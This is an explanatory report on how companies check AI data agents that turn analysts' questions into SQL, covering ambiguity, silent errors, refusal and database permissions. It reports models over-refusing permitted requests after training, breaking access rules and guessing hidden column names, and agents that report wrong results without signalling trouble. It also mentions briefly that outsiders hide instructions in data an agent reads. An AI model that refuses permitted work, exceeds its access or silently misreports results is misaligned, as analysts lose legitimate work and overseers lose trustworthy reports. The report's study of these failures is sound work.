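# Human oversight and request validation for AI agents that process data for analysts

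## What a data agent does with an analyst's request

A data agent is an AI system that carries out a data task by choosing the sources, writing and running the queries or code, and reporting the result. The analyst is the person who asks for the work and uses the result, and does not need to know how to write a query. Companies already use data agents heavily. Uber's QueryGPT handles more than 1.2 million queries a month, according to *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for data agents.

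When a data team wrote the query, somebody who understood the tables looked at it, without anyone having to plan that safeguard. Sending the request to an agent removes it. An interface that turns one question into one query still lets the user read the query, but *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, points out that an agent that plans and runs many steps does most of the work out of the user's sight. Companies therefore add checks, which are automatic or human steps that can stop, question or correct what the agent does. A check may be a question back to the analyst, a limit on permissions, a test of the query, an approval by a person or a second model, or a review of the finished work. What each check can catch depends on what happens between the question and the answer.

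### From question to answer

Suppose an analyst at a retailer types "net revenue by customer segment for last quarter". The retailer keeps its records in a data warehouse, a database that gathers data from sales, shipping and other systems for analysis. To keep the arithmetic easy, this example has only two orders in the quarter.

| Table in the warehouse | Contents |
|---|---|
| orders | Order 1: 100, from a business customer. Order 2: 60, from a private customer |
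| shipments | Two shipments for order 1, one for order 2 |
| refunds | 20 on order 1 |
| customers | The segment of each customer (business or private) |

The retailer defines net revenue as orders minus refunds, so the right total is 100 + 60 − 20 = 140, of which 80 comes from business customers and 60 from private ones.

The agent begins by interpreting the request, and an ambiguous request can go wrong at this step. The agent has to decide what "net" subtracts, whether "last quarter" follows the calendar or the company's financial year, and which of several possible groupings "segment" refers to. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) discusses a similar question, which asks for the region with the highest average revenue per active customer. An agent could confidently name a region after using total revenue instead of the average, or after grouping by sales office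 instead of the customer's region.

Next the agent looks for tables. A language model only produces text, so it reaches the database through tool calls. The model writes the name of a function and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the output to the model. The database agent in *DataSTORM* (2026), a research system for exploring large databases, has four tools. It can list the tables with short descriptions, run a query, run Python code on a query's results, and stop, which makes the last query the final answer.

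The retailer's four tables are easy to search, but real warehouses are harder. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses synthetic databases to show why. Its imitation of a bank's database has 177 tables and uses four names for a customer: CUSTOMER, PARTY, CLIENT and COUNTERPARTY. An agent can still miss a table in the retailer's smaller database, and if it never finds the refunds table, it will report 160.

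Then the agent writes the query, normally in SQL, the standard language for telling a database which rows to fetch and how to filter, combine and add them up. Most business questions need a join, which matches rows from two tables on a shared value such as an order number. A correct query for the example could look like this:

```sql
SELECT c.segment,
       SUM(o.amount - COALESCE(r.refunded, 0)) AS net_revenue
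FROM orders o
JOIN customers c ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id
LEFT JOIN (SELECT order_id, SUM(amount) AS refunded
           FROM refunds GROUP BY order_id) r
       ON r.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.order_date >= DATE '2026-07-01'
  AND o.order_date <  DATE '2026-10-01'
GROUP BY c.segment;
```

The WHERE lines keep only the quarter's orders. The first join attaches each customer's segment, and the second attaches refunds. LEFT keeps orders that have no refund, and COALESCE counts the missing refund as zero. Without LEFT, the database would drop order 2 and return a total of 80. An extra join to the shipments table would make the total too high, because order 1 would appear twice and its 100 would be counted twice. The database would run all of these versions without reporting an error.

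After running the query, the agent checks the result and either tries again or goes on to the report. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes this loop in one system for company data, with separate stages for choosing tables, writing SQL, validating it, running it, reporting and handling errors. If the database rejects a query because of a missing comma or a misspelt column, a repair step makes up to two quick fixes. For a deeper error, such as a column that does not exist, the system rewrites the query using the history of what failed, and it gives up after three such retries. These repairs start only when execution fails, so a query that runs and returns 160 does not trigger them.

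The last step where the agent can make an error is reporting the result. It turns rows into a sentence or a chart, and the sentence can fail to match the rows. Dutta and Moharir give the example of a query that returns region A and an answer that names region B.

### Silent errors and visible failures

A visible failure is easy to notice because it produces a sign such as an error message or a failed test, while a silent error produces a plausible result and no error message. Data agents are hard to oversee mostly because silent errors are so common.

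In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own plan as it works, on 1,054 tasks from three public benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no trouble. Only 84 tasks ended with no result. In one case, the agent was asked to set two top-five rankings side by side but didn't specify how their rows matched, so the database paired every row in one with every row in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. In another, a join dropped a whole year from the data. Yan and colleagues classified these failures themselves while presenting a rival system, which is a reason not to rely on the exact split, but wrong results would still outnumber missing ones even if many of the 405 were classified differently.

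Dutta and Moharir also found, on a smaller scale, that a query can run and still return the wrong result. They gave a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 questions from a public test set, BIRD Mini-Dev. When the model wrote SQL directly, 84 of the queries ran and 20 gave the right result. The count of right results is uncertain because Ma and colleagues cite an error rate of 52.8% in the test set's annotations. Stronger models do better, but their accuracy still falls as databases grow. Mishra and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompts that linked each question to the relevant tables. Among the queries that ran, 87.4% matched the reference result on databases of ten tables, and 68.7% did on databases of about 170.

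A wrong query can also produce a correct number. In Dutta and Moharir's direct-SQL test, 11 of the 20 correct answers came from a computation that failed their checks. For example, the retailer's agent could leave out refunds in a quarter that had none, and nobody would notice the error until the next quarter.

Sometimes the tool is at fault. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an audit of its own test environment, a simulated company database of 415 people, which found that one tool ignored any field name it did not recognise. A query meant to filter the list therefore returned all 415 records, and the agent carried on as if the filter had worked. When the tool did not recognise a query's syntax, it returned an empty list, and the agent concluded there was nothing to do.

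### OpenAI's in-house agent

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, January 2026) is the fullest public description of a data agent at work inside a company. It covers a tool for OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's data platform then served more than 3,500 employees and held over 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets. By May it had grown to 1.5 exabytes and 90,000 datasets, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), which draws on an interview with Emma Tang, the head of the platform team.

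At that size, finding the right table is hard. One employee complained of many near-identical tables, only some of which include logged-out users. Tang told VentureBeat that this was the agent's biggest problem, and that the model tended to settle on a table too confidently and start the analysis. Her team changed the instructions so that the agent spends longer comparing tables. Choosing the wrong data seemed to be a smaller problem on Ma and colleagues' benchmark of 104 questions. The best agent got 57% right on a single attempt, and 90% of the wrong answers came from bad planning or faulty code rather than from choosing the wrong data. But fifteen of the benchmark's seventeen datasets have six tables or fewer, so it hardly tests the kind of search that OpenAI's agent struggles with.

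To help the agent tell tables apart, OpenAI supplies it with six layers of context:

- the structure of each table, the tables that feed it, and past queries on it
- descriptions and warnings written by people who know the data
- notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes by reading the code that produces each table
- company documents and Slack messages, including the agreed definitions of important metrics
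- a memory of corrections from earlier conversations
- live queries to the warehouse, for when the other layers are missing or out of date

When an analyst asks a question, the software retrieves the table descriptions that match it best, adds relevant memories and documents, and starts the loop of querying and inspecting. According to ByteByteGo, the team first connected about 40 tools, but the model kept picking the wrong ones until the team cut the number to around 13.

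If a request is unclear, the agent asks for clarification. If nobody replies, it uses a default. For example, if a question about business growth gives no dates, the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days. This lets the work continue, but somebody has to notice the assumption later, so the agent summarises its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the underlying query results.

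The agent has pass-through access, meaning it can reach only what the requesting analyst may already reach. Tang added that it can write only to a temporary test area, which the team wipes from time to time, and that it never appears in public channels.

OpenAI also tests the agent on a set of questions with handwritten reference queries. The test software sends each question to the agent, runs the SQL it returns, and compares the SQL and the resulting data with the reference. A grading model then gives a score and an explanation, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. These tests run continuously during development and can show that a new version has become worse at answering a known question. They cannot show whether the agent has correctly answered a question that has no reference query.

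Earlier in 2026 OpenAI told VentureBeat that it had no plans to sell the tool. On 10 September it launched a generalised version, the Data agent in ChatGPT Work, its workplace product. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) describes an agent that connects to warehouses such as Snowflake, Databricks and BigQuery. It takes business definitions from a company's semantic layer, a maintained record that ties terms like "net revenue" to tables and formulas. The agent can query only the rows and columns that the connected account has permission to access.

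The larger change is that the product can also share findings through Slack or email and carry out actions in connected tools once the user approves them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that separate settings control which actions are available and when ChatGPT asks before using one. Users are responsible for the remaining checks. OpenAI's *Using the Data plugin in ChatGPT Work and Codex* advises them to check the source, time period, filters and metric definition before relying on a result, and to review the destination and content before approving an action. This advice is sensible, but following it is quite demanding for the "non-engineers" whom one customer praises the product for reaching.

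All of this, including the interviews, comes from OpenAI, and it doesn't include an error rate. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, reports that the company has published no accuracy figure for the product and has mentioned only an internal comparison with its own data tools. OpenAI says that nearly all of its product team uses data agents in ChatGPT Work, which is evidence that people like them.

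### Four kinds of harm

An agent that reads, writes and sends messages can do harm in four ways, and a check that works well against one may be useless against another.

A wrong answer is a result that does not correctly answer the question, such as a total of 160 when the right total is 140. A forbidden read happens when the agent opens data that the analyst has no right to see, such as customers' payment details, while computing a segment total. The total may still be correct. A damaging change alters or deletes data that should have stayed as it was. For example, if the analyst asks the agent to mark refunded orders as closed and the update lacks a filter, it also closes order 2, which was not refunded. A disclosure puts data in front of people who should not have it. OpenAI warns on its help page that publishing a dashboard copies the underlying data into the published site, so an analyst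 who is allowed to see the figures can easily pass them to colleagues who are not.

| Check | Wrong answer | Forbidden read | Damaging change | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation of the request | If the wording is unclear | If the request names the data | If the request names the change | If the request names the recipient |
| Permissions | No | Yes | Yes, if the account cannot write there | In part: they limit what the agent can reach and where it can send |
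| Automatic tests of queries and results | Some, such as repeated rows | Only with a rule about which tables are off limits | Yes, if they show the effect first | Only with a rule about recipients or content |
| Approval by a person or second model | Seldom: a wrong query looks normal | If the reviewer sees the tables and knows the rules | Yes, if the reviewer sees the effect | Yes, if the reviewer sees the content and recipient |
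| Review of finished work | Yes, if the reviewer examines the query | Afterwards, from logs | Afterwards | Afterwards |

Permissions and human approval are weakest against wrong answers, which are the main risk in the most ordinary request. When an analyst asks for net revenue by segment, the agent only reads data the analyst is allowed to see, and no data leaves the company. Permission checks therefore allow the query, and a person asked to approve it would probably do so. But if the agent has missed the refunds table, the report shows net revenue of 100 for business customers and 60 for private customers, a lead of 40 when the true lead is 20. A manager who moves the sales budget because of that report has made a bad decision.

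A correct query can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Xu and colleagues show an exchange in which an employee asked why use of ChatGPT's connectors had dipped in December. The agent answered that a logging fault, which began on 13 November 2025, had caused the system to undercount. Because the count in the warehouse had fallen, an agent without information about the fault could have run a correct query, reported the dip, and led a team to try to repair a feature that was working.

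## Checking the request before work begins

An agent can catch some mistakes by checking the request before it runs any query. This check sorts requests into four classes: answerable, ambiguous, unanswerable from the available data, and not allowed.

To classify a request, the system works out its possible readings, which are interpretations precise enough to write as queries. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) defines an ambiguous question as one with several plausible readings. The system must also check the analyst's rights to the tables each reading uses, because whether a request is allowed depends on who is asking as well as on the wording.

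| Class | How the system recognises it | Example at the retailer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | One reading, and the data can support it | "Total value of orders placed in August 2026" | Run the query |
| Ambiguous | Several plausible readings | "Net revenue by customer segment for last quarter" | Ask, or assume a default and state it |
| Unanswerable | No reading that the data can support | "Profit by segment", when no table holds costs | Decline and name what is missing |
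| Not allowed | The analyst has no right to the data or the change | "Card numbers of customers with refunds" | Decline and point to the data owner, who decides on access |

When an analyst lacks access to a table, OpenAI's in-house agent either tells them or uses another dataset that they may access, according to Xu and colleagues. The substitute may cover different customers or dates, so the agent needs to name it in the answer. A refusal can also reveal information. Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL?* (2026), an article that promotes one of the company's own database products, warns that table names and error messages can reveal how a company's systems are built. A refusal that mentions a table called "planned_layoffs" would also suggest to the analyst that the company is planning layoffs.

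### Three ambiguities in an ordinary request

The retailer's agent has to settle at least three things before it can write the query for "net revenue by customer segment for last quarter," even though the request sounds clear.

If an analyst asks in early October for a retailer's data from "last quarter", the request could mean two different periods. The last calendar quarter is July to September. If the retailer's financial year starts in February, however, its last complete financial quarter is May to July, which shares only one month with the calendar quarter.

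The retailer defines net revenue as orders minus refunds but doesn't specify which date determines when a refund counts. If the retailer paid the refund of 20 on 5 October, net revenue for July to September is 140 when refunds are counted by order date and 160 when they are counted by payment date.

**Segment as of which date?** Suppose the customer behind order 2 was a private customer in August and registered as a business on 1 October. The result is 80 for business and 60 for private customers if the agent uses the segment at the time of the order, but 140 and zero if it uses today's segment. If the customers table keeps only the current segment, the agent cannot calculate the first result from the data, and if it simply joins the table, it will return the second without mentioning that it used today's segment.

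The three choices have two options each, so the request has eight possible readings. Picking from eight full sentences would be tiresome for the analyst, and each further two-option choice would double the list, so it is better to settle each choice separately.

### Ask, assume or decline

Asking the analyst to clarify a request lets them choose what it means, but it interrupts them and stops the work until they reply. Assuming a default keeps the work moving, and stating the default gives the analyst a chance to correct it. Declining makes sense when no interpretation of the request is workable or when the rules forbid it. If the request is only ambiguous, declining is usually the worst option because the analyst gets nothing.

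A simple comparison of expected costs decides between asking and assuming. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost of the question. A question costs c every time, while guessing costs p × L on average. The agent should therefore ask when

p × L > c.

Suppose the probability p that the agent guesses wrong is 0.3, a wrong guess causes the analyst 60 minutes of rework, and a question takes 2 minutes. Guessing leads to 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes of rework on average, so the agent should ask. With these times, it should ask whenever p is above 2/60, or about 3%.

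The 60-minute figure assumes that somebody notices the mistake. Suppose instead that the analyst misses half of the wrong guesses, and that each missed one leads to a bad decision that wastes 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. Then L is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 2,400 = 1,230 minutes, guessing wastes 369 minutes on average, and asking is better even if the agent is 99.8% sure. L can also be very large when the request is to change data rather than read it.

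Stating the assumption lowers L. If the analyst reads "I used each customer's current segment", sees that it is wrong and gets a corrected table in 3 minutes, guessing loses only 0.9 minutes on average, so the agent should not ask. But this depends heavily on the analyst reading the note. If they overlook it one time in ten, and each oversight still loses 2,400 minutes, L rises to about 243 minutes and the agent should ask.

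Some ambiguities don't matter because every reading of the request gives the same number. If no customer has changed segment since July, asking about the segment date wastes two minutes. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) describe software that runs the candidate queries and asks about a choice only if two runs that differ in that choice alone give different answers. They tested it on 120 simulated sales tasks, each with 16 combinations of what the user meant and how to treat doubtful duplicate records. Running one query and reporting the result gave a wrong answer in 580 of 1,920 trials. Asking about all four open choices every time removed the errors, but 79% of those questions were irrelevant to the answer. The versions that asked only after finding a difference also made no errors, and they averaged fewer than one question per trial.

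Asking fewer questions required about 13 to 15 query runs per trial, which take little compute on a small test database but could take a lot on a data warehouse. The procedure guarantees a correct answer only if the candidates include the correct reading of the request and the user replies truthfully, and the simulation ensured both.

Two readings of a request can also give the same result now but different results once the data changes. Liang and colleagues took 1,206 pairs of competing queries from an older test set, swapped two values in one column of the data, and found that 424 pairs that had agreed before the swap now differed. An agent that saves a query for a quarterly report should therefore record which reading it used, even if the choice makes no difference this quarter.

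### How well models handle ambiguous requests

To apply the rule, an agent must first notice that a request can be read in more than one way. Researchers have tested this mostly on models that turn questions into SQL. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes two of the earlier test sets. AmbiQT (2023) makes questions ambiguous by adding near-duplicate columns and tables to existing databases. AMBROSIA (2024) uses ambiguous wording, such as "orders and refunds from business customers", where "from business customers" may or may not apply to the orders. Both test whether a model can produce a query for each reading, but neither has the model talk to a user.

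*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a conversation in which the model could ask the user about unclear requests. Expert annotators made 600 clearly specified tasks unclear, for example by using a vague phrase such as "elderly people" or deleting a definition from the reference documents. The average task had about four such gaps. A second language model played the user and had the missing details. The model under test could ask up to three more questions than the task had gaps, and it received a follow-up task if its query was correct.

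GPT-5 completed both parts of only 8.67% of the tasks when the conversation followed a fixed script. It completed 17.00% when it could choose between asking, exploring the database and submitting a query, which is closer to how a data agent works. The best score in the scripted version was 16.33%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are from 2025, and both poor questions and poor SQL lowered their scores. To separate the two, Huo and colleagues gave GPT-5 the clarification dialogues that two other models had conducted. It then solved significantly more tasks, so its own questions were part of the problem. The benchmark has no tasks that are clear from the start, so it doesn't measure how often a model asks unnecessary questions.

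In *ARCS*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for ambiguities that nobody had planted. They had a model write questions about six existing databases, kept 101 that were both realistic and ambiguous, and spent an average of 2.5 hours per question writing down every valid reading. For example, "total sales revenue" depends on how refunded and cancelled orders are treated. GPT-6 Sol got the right result in 52% of tasks, compared with 75% when it was given the correct reading in advance. The older GPT-5 wrote worse SQL but reached 58%, because it found all the ambiguities in 59% of tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-6 Sol. But in every task where GPT-5 found all the real ambiguities, it also raised at least one false one.

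The form of the question also affects how much the user has to read and write. With o4-mini, multiple-choice questions roughly halved Hu and colleagues' estimate of this effort compared with free conversation, and accuracy was almost the same (42% with multiple choice, 44% with free conversation).

Models also tend not to disclose choices that they understand. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) give the example of the average daily rental price of two films, one costing $6 for two days and the other $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. They built 204 tests, each with three versions of a request: one for each reading and one that leaves the choice open. They prompted the models to state their assumptions and supply any other supported reading.

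When a question's wording allowed two readings and a model could compute both on request, it gave both in only 15% (GPT-6 Luna) to 58% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) of cases. Across all the tests, the models mentioned the choice in 38% to 70% of cases. They almost never raised a choice that the wording had already settled. An unmentioned choice can greatly change the answer. For one question in the BIRD test set, counting rows gives 2,260 accounts, while counting each account once gives 55.

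Xu, Lin and Ma got better results by using one model call to list the possible readings of a request and separate calls to answer each one. The user sees one answer, with the others as alternatives. Compared with a single answer, this returned every reading for 63 percentage points more of their own open requests and 29 points more of those in AMBROSIA, with no loss of precision on clear requests. With a simulated user, it also needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question first. It takes two to three model calls per request, which seems worthwhile when the readings are few and take little compute to run.

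When the analyst picks an interpretation, the agent should keep the original request and add the choice as one extra sentence. Rewriting the whole request, which several current systems do, lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 10.5 points in the same study. The rewritten version usually kept the analyst's choice but lost another detail, such as a formula or a column.

### Declining when the answer is doubtful

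*LatentRefusal* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions, which have several valid readings, from unanswerable ones, which have no basis in the database. It proposes a gate that uses the model's internal signals to determine whether the model should write any SQL. Without a gate like this, models usually answer these questions anyway.

In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far instructions can change that. They planted a flaw, such as contradictory conditions or a missing column, in each of 1,800 question-and-database pairs and tested 16 models on the flawed and original versions.

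| Instruction to the model | Flawed questions recognised | Original questions for which it wrote a query |
|---|---|---|
| Write a query | 32% | 99% |
| The question may contain errors, so check it first | 67% | 90% |
| The question is flawed, so examine it critically | 93% | 52% |

The stricter instructions raised the catch rate, the share of flawed questions that the check stops, but they also produced more false blocks, where it stops a good request. The last instruction was untrue for the original questions, so that row partly measures how readily models accept a false statement in the prompt. The middle instruction is the realistic option, and some models handled it well. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recognised 71% of the flaws and still wrote queries for 99.5% of the original questions. Some of the apparent false blocks may have been justified, because Lin and colleagues drew many of their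 original questions from BIRD, and Xu, Lin and Ma found that one in ten of BIRD's development questions leaves open a choice that changes the answer.

With the middle instruction, models recognised 97% of questions with contradictory conditions but only 24% of ambiguous ones. A general warning to look for errors is therefore a reasonable check for impossible requests but a poor one for ambiguous requests such as "net revenue by segment". Adding examples of unanswerable questions may help models recognise impossible requests. *Query Carefully* (2025) gave a Llama model such examples for a biomedical database, along with explicit rules for declining, and the examples did not make it worse at answering the answerable questions.

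Selective answering replaces the yes-or-no judgement with a confidence score. The system answers if the score is above a threshold and otherwise declines or passes the request to a person. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the answers, but it also leaves more analysts without one. Here is how that could look for 100 requests, with invented numbers:

| Threshold | Requests answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
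|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 70 | 12 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 2 | 5% |

The right confidence threshold depends on how harmful an error is. If a correct answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −9, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 90%. TrustSQL, a 2024 benchmark, scores models in a similar way, rewarding them for declining when they cannot answer reliably and penalising wrong answers. A confidence score of 0.9 is useful here only if answers with that score are right about 90% of the time.

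A common way to get a score is to have the model write the query several times and see how often the results agree. This works badly for ambiguous requests. When Xu, Lin and Ma took five samples for each of 55 open requests, no model produced both readings for more than 14 of the requests. The samples mostly repeated one reading, so they could agree and still miss what the analyst meant.

Some methods come with a statistical guarantee, for example that no more than 5% of the answers are wrong. In the simplest version, a team fixes the threshold, collects test questions with known answers, and counts the errors among those the system answers. If the system answers 59 questions and gets them all right, the team can claim an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence, because a system that was wrong 5% of the time would have only a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of doing so.

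The calculation assumes that future questions come from the same mix as the test questions, that the reference answers are correct, and that the team did not choose the threshold by looking at those results. Conformal prediction, a more general family of methods, also needs new questions to resemble the old ones. Data teams break this assumption whenever they add a table, change a definition or let a new department use the agent. The guarantee is also an average over all answers, so it could hold even if every answer about refunds is wrong. The error count is also unreliable when an ambiguous question has only one reference answer.

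### What a semantic layer settles

A company can remove many ambiguities in advance by writing its definitions into a semantic layer. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), such a layer also limits which joins and filters the model may use. At the retailer, the agent would match "net revenue" to an entry in the layer, and software would turn that entry into SQL that subtracts refunds from orders. The agent would not have to invent a formula and could not miss the refunds table.

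This can work very well on clearly worded questions. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94.15% accuracy on 547 tasks from Spider 2.0, a benchmark modelled on company databases. But the paper warns against fitting the layer too closely to the test questions, and Hu and colleagues describe the questions in such benchmarks as long and often over-specified. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the approach would handle short questions from hurried analysts.

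A layer settles only the choices its authors foresaw. It will probably define net revenue, but Xu, Lin and Ma point out that choices specific to one request stay open, such as what to do with ties or which rows belong in a ratio. At the retailer, the segment date could easily be one of these choices. In Microsoft's example, a model of the business records that each salesman belongs to a region but omits that a query must first pick the newest version of each row. A layer can also go out of date, or contain one definition of revenue from finance and another from sales.

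The company can set a house rule for recurring choices of this kind. Hu and colleagues put their rules for ties and rounding in the model's instructions so that the model does not treat these choices as ambiguous every time. If a term has no definition, the agent still has to notice that it is missing. *GROUND* (2026), which uses a semantic layer to enforce rules on generated SQL, reports that whether the agent recognises an undefined metric and chooses to ask about it still depends on how capable the model is.

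### Can the analyst answer the question?

One objection to clarifying questions is that the analyst may be unable to answer them. An analyst who uses an agent because they don't know the tables may not know whether refunds should follow the order date or the payment date, and may pick one just to get on with their work.

The simulated users in these benchmarks always know what they mean. Huo and colleagues tested seven models with both their simulated user and real people, and the models' success rates with the two correlated at 0.84, but the people were experts. The measured benefits of asking clarifying questions are therefore best seen as an upper limit for ordinary analysts.

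Two studies with real users give the objection some support. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), questions that clinicians wrote themselves triggered a request for clarification in 24.8% of cases, compared with 1.8% for questions prepared in advance. Of the 42 exchanges, 64.3% depended on knowledge of medicine or of how health records store medical information. The participants were physicians with long experience of such records, and a new employee querying a company's data warehouse would have less experience to draw on. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) tested a visual interface for choosing between readings of a question. Its users completed 84.4% of their tasks, but seven of the twelve had trouble at least once because they could not find the reading they had started with. After some prompting, they chose a different one that satisfied them, which may have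 been because they understood their question better by then or because the interface had led them away from what they originally meant.

The rule for asking can account for this. If q is the chance that the result is still wrong after the analyst replies, a question reduces the risk by only p − q, and the agent should ask when (p − q) × L > c. With p at 0.3, L at 60 minutes and c at 2 minutes, asking saves 12 minutes on average if q is 0.1, but only 1.2 minutes if q is 0.28, which is less than the 2 minutes the question takes. If q is higher than p, asking makes an error more likely, and the analyst will probably be slower to doubt a figure that they chose themselves.

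The objection holds for some questions, so each question should go to a person who can answer it. The retailer's analyst knows which quarter their meeting is about. They may not know when a refund counts, but the finance team does, and once it has answered, the company can store the rule in the semantic layer. The analyst can choose the segment date if the agent describes the options in terms they can judge. Most analysts could choose between "80 business and 60 private, by segment when the customer ordered" and "140 business and nothing private, by segment today", even though few could choose between the two join conditions.

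## Permissions: whose access the agent uses

An analyst can word a request perfectly and still have no right to the data it needs. The database checks the permissions of whichever account sends the query, so the account the agent uses determines which data it can retrieve. The agent can work under the analyst's identity, under its own account, or with a credential limited to one task.

### From login to the database's decision

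With pass-through access, a request for net revenue by segment goes through these steps:

1. The analyst signs in through the company's login system.
2. The login system gives the agent's software a token, a temporary digital key tied to that analyst.
3. The software sends the agent's query to the database along with the token.
4. The database looks up the analyst's permissions and compares them with the tables and columns in the query.
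5. The database runs the query or returns an error, and logs the attempt under the analyst's name.

A service account belongs to the agent or application and has its own permissions. The analyst signs in to the application, which then connects to the database with its own password. The database checks the service account's permissions without identifying the analyst. If analysts have different rights, the application has to enforce the differences, and a gap in that code could let every analyst read whatever the account can read. Companies use service accounts anyway because they are easy to set up, and because a report that runs at 3 a.m. has no signed-in analyst.

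A task credential is narrower than either. Software looks at the request and issues a token for that task. The token might last 15 minutes and allow the agent only to read orders, refunds and two columns of the customers table. It should grant only permissions that the analyst already has and the task needs. Those needs are hard to work out in advance. If the agent also needs the shipments table halfway through, it has to request a wider credential.

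| | Pass-through access | Service account | Task credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights the database checks | The analyst's | The account's | Those the analyst has and the task needs |
| If the analyst has few rights | The agent has equally few | The agent may have far more | The agent has as few or fewer |
| If the analyst is an administrator | The agent can do whatever an administrator can | Depends on the account | The agent can do only what the task needs |
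| Main cost | Needs a signed-in analyst | The application must tell analysts apart | Somebody or something must predict the task's needs |

The boundaries between these arrangements depend on how a company sets them up. In the product OpenAI launched in September, administrators choose which data connections are available and which roles can use them. If a team connects one shared account, every member gets that account's access, so it is effectively a service account.

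### Tables, columns and rows

Most companies attach permissions to roles, such as "sales analyst", and then assign people to the roles. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the retailer could write:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON orders, refunds TO sales_analyst;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, segment) ON customers TO sales_analyst;
```

The first line is a table restriction, which lets the role read only these two tables. The second is a column restriction, which lets it read a customer's segment but not their card number. A row restriction works like a hidden filter on every query. For example, it could limit an analyst who looks after private customers to those customers' orders.

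These restrictions affect queries in different ways. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, point out that MySQL returns an error when a query breaks an access rule, while Snowflake can mask the forbidden values without stopping the query. The agent can explain an error to the analyst, but masking and row filters can make an answer wrong without any warning. If the analyst for private customers asks for the company's total net revenue, the row filter removes order 1 and the query returns 60 instead of 140. The filter has worked correctly, but the agent could easily report 60 as the company's total. The agent should therefore look up which row restrictions apply to the account and mention them beside the figure.

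### The confused deputy

Suppose the retailer's human resources team uses the same agent as the sales team, so the service account can read the payroll table. A sales analyst asks which stores earn the most revenue per euro of staff costs. The agent joins the payroll table to the orders table and answers. One store has a single employee, so the analyst now knows that person's salary.

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Someone with limited access gets a program with broader access, the deputy, to use that access on their behalf. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The sales analyst asked a reasonable question, and the database correctly applied the rules for the account that sent the query.

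Pass-through access solves this version of the problem, because the agent has no rights beyond the analyst's. It helps less when the analyst has broad rights and the misleading request comes from someone else, such as an outsider who hides instructions in data that the agent reads.

### Why written instructions are not permissions

A company could leave the service account as it is and tell the agent not to show payroll data to sales analysts. The language model usually follows an instruction like this in its prompt, but nothing forces it to. A database rule applies to the finished query, no matter how the model came to write it.

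Fei and Yang measured how often models break access rules they are given. They took three public test sets with 53 databases and used a model to invent plausible job roles and access rules, which people then reviewed. Each tested model received a question, a role and the role's permissions, and had to write a permitted query or refuse. The table gives the share of all requests in which the model broke the rules.

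| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-Arctic-R1-7B, a small SQL specialist | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

In one way these figures understate the problem, because they include requests that the role permitted. Models that never refused broke the rules in about 66% of the BIRD cases, so a model should have refused roughly two-thirds of those requests. GPT-5 probably failed to refuse about one in six of that two-thirds.

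In another way they overstate it, because Fei and Yang also count a violation when the model should have refused but wrote a query that used only permitted columns. Such cases made up about 126 of GPT-5-mini's 194 violations on BIRD. These queries give wrong answers but don't read forbidden data.

This distinction matters when the fix is to hide forbidden columns from the model by leaving them out of the table descriptions. Hiding them helped several weaker models, but GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. It guessed the names of real hidden columns more often (144 cases, up from 69) and more often built an answer from the remaining columns (266 cases, up from 126). Database permissions would block the 144 guesses but allow the 266 substitute queries, which would run normally and answer a different question from the one the analyst asked.

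After Fei and Yang trained a small SQL model on examples with access rules, its violations on Spider fell from 50% to 6%. But it then refused 20% of all requests even though the role permitted them, and the share of permitted requests it answered correctly fell from 61% to 45%. Adding examples to the prompt had no consistent effect.

A second model can check the query against the rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) compared this with having one model do everything. On the BIRD benchmark, GPT-4o-mini refused 76% of forbidden requests when it worked alone and 95% when a separate call checked the SQL. About a quarter of the refusals were still mistaken. When the prompts included worked examples, the two-step version did worse than the single model on a score that combines missed and mistaken refusals.

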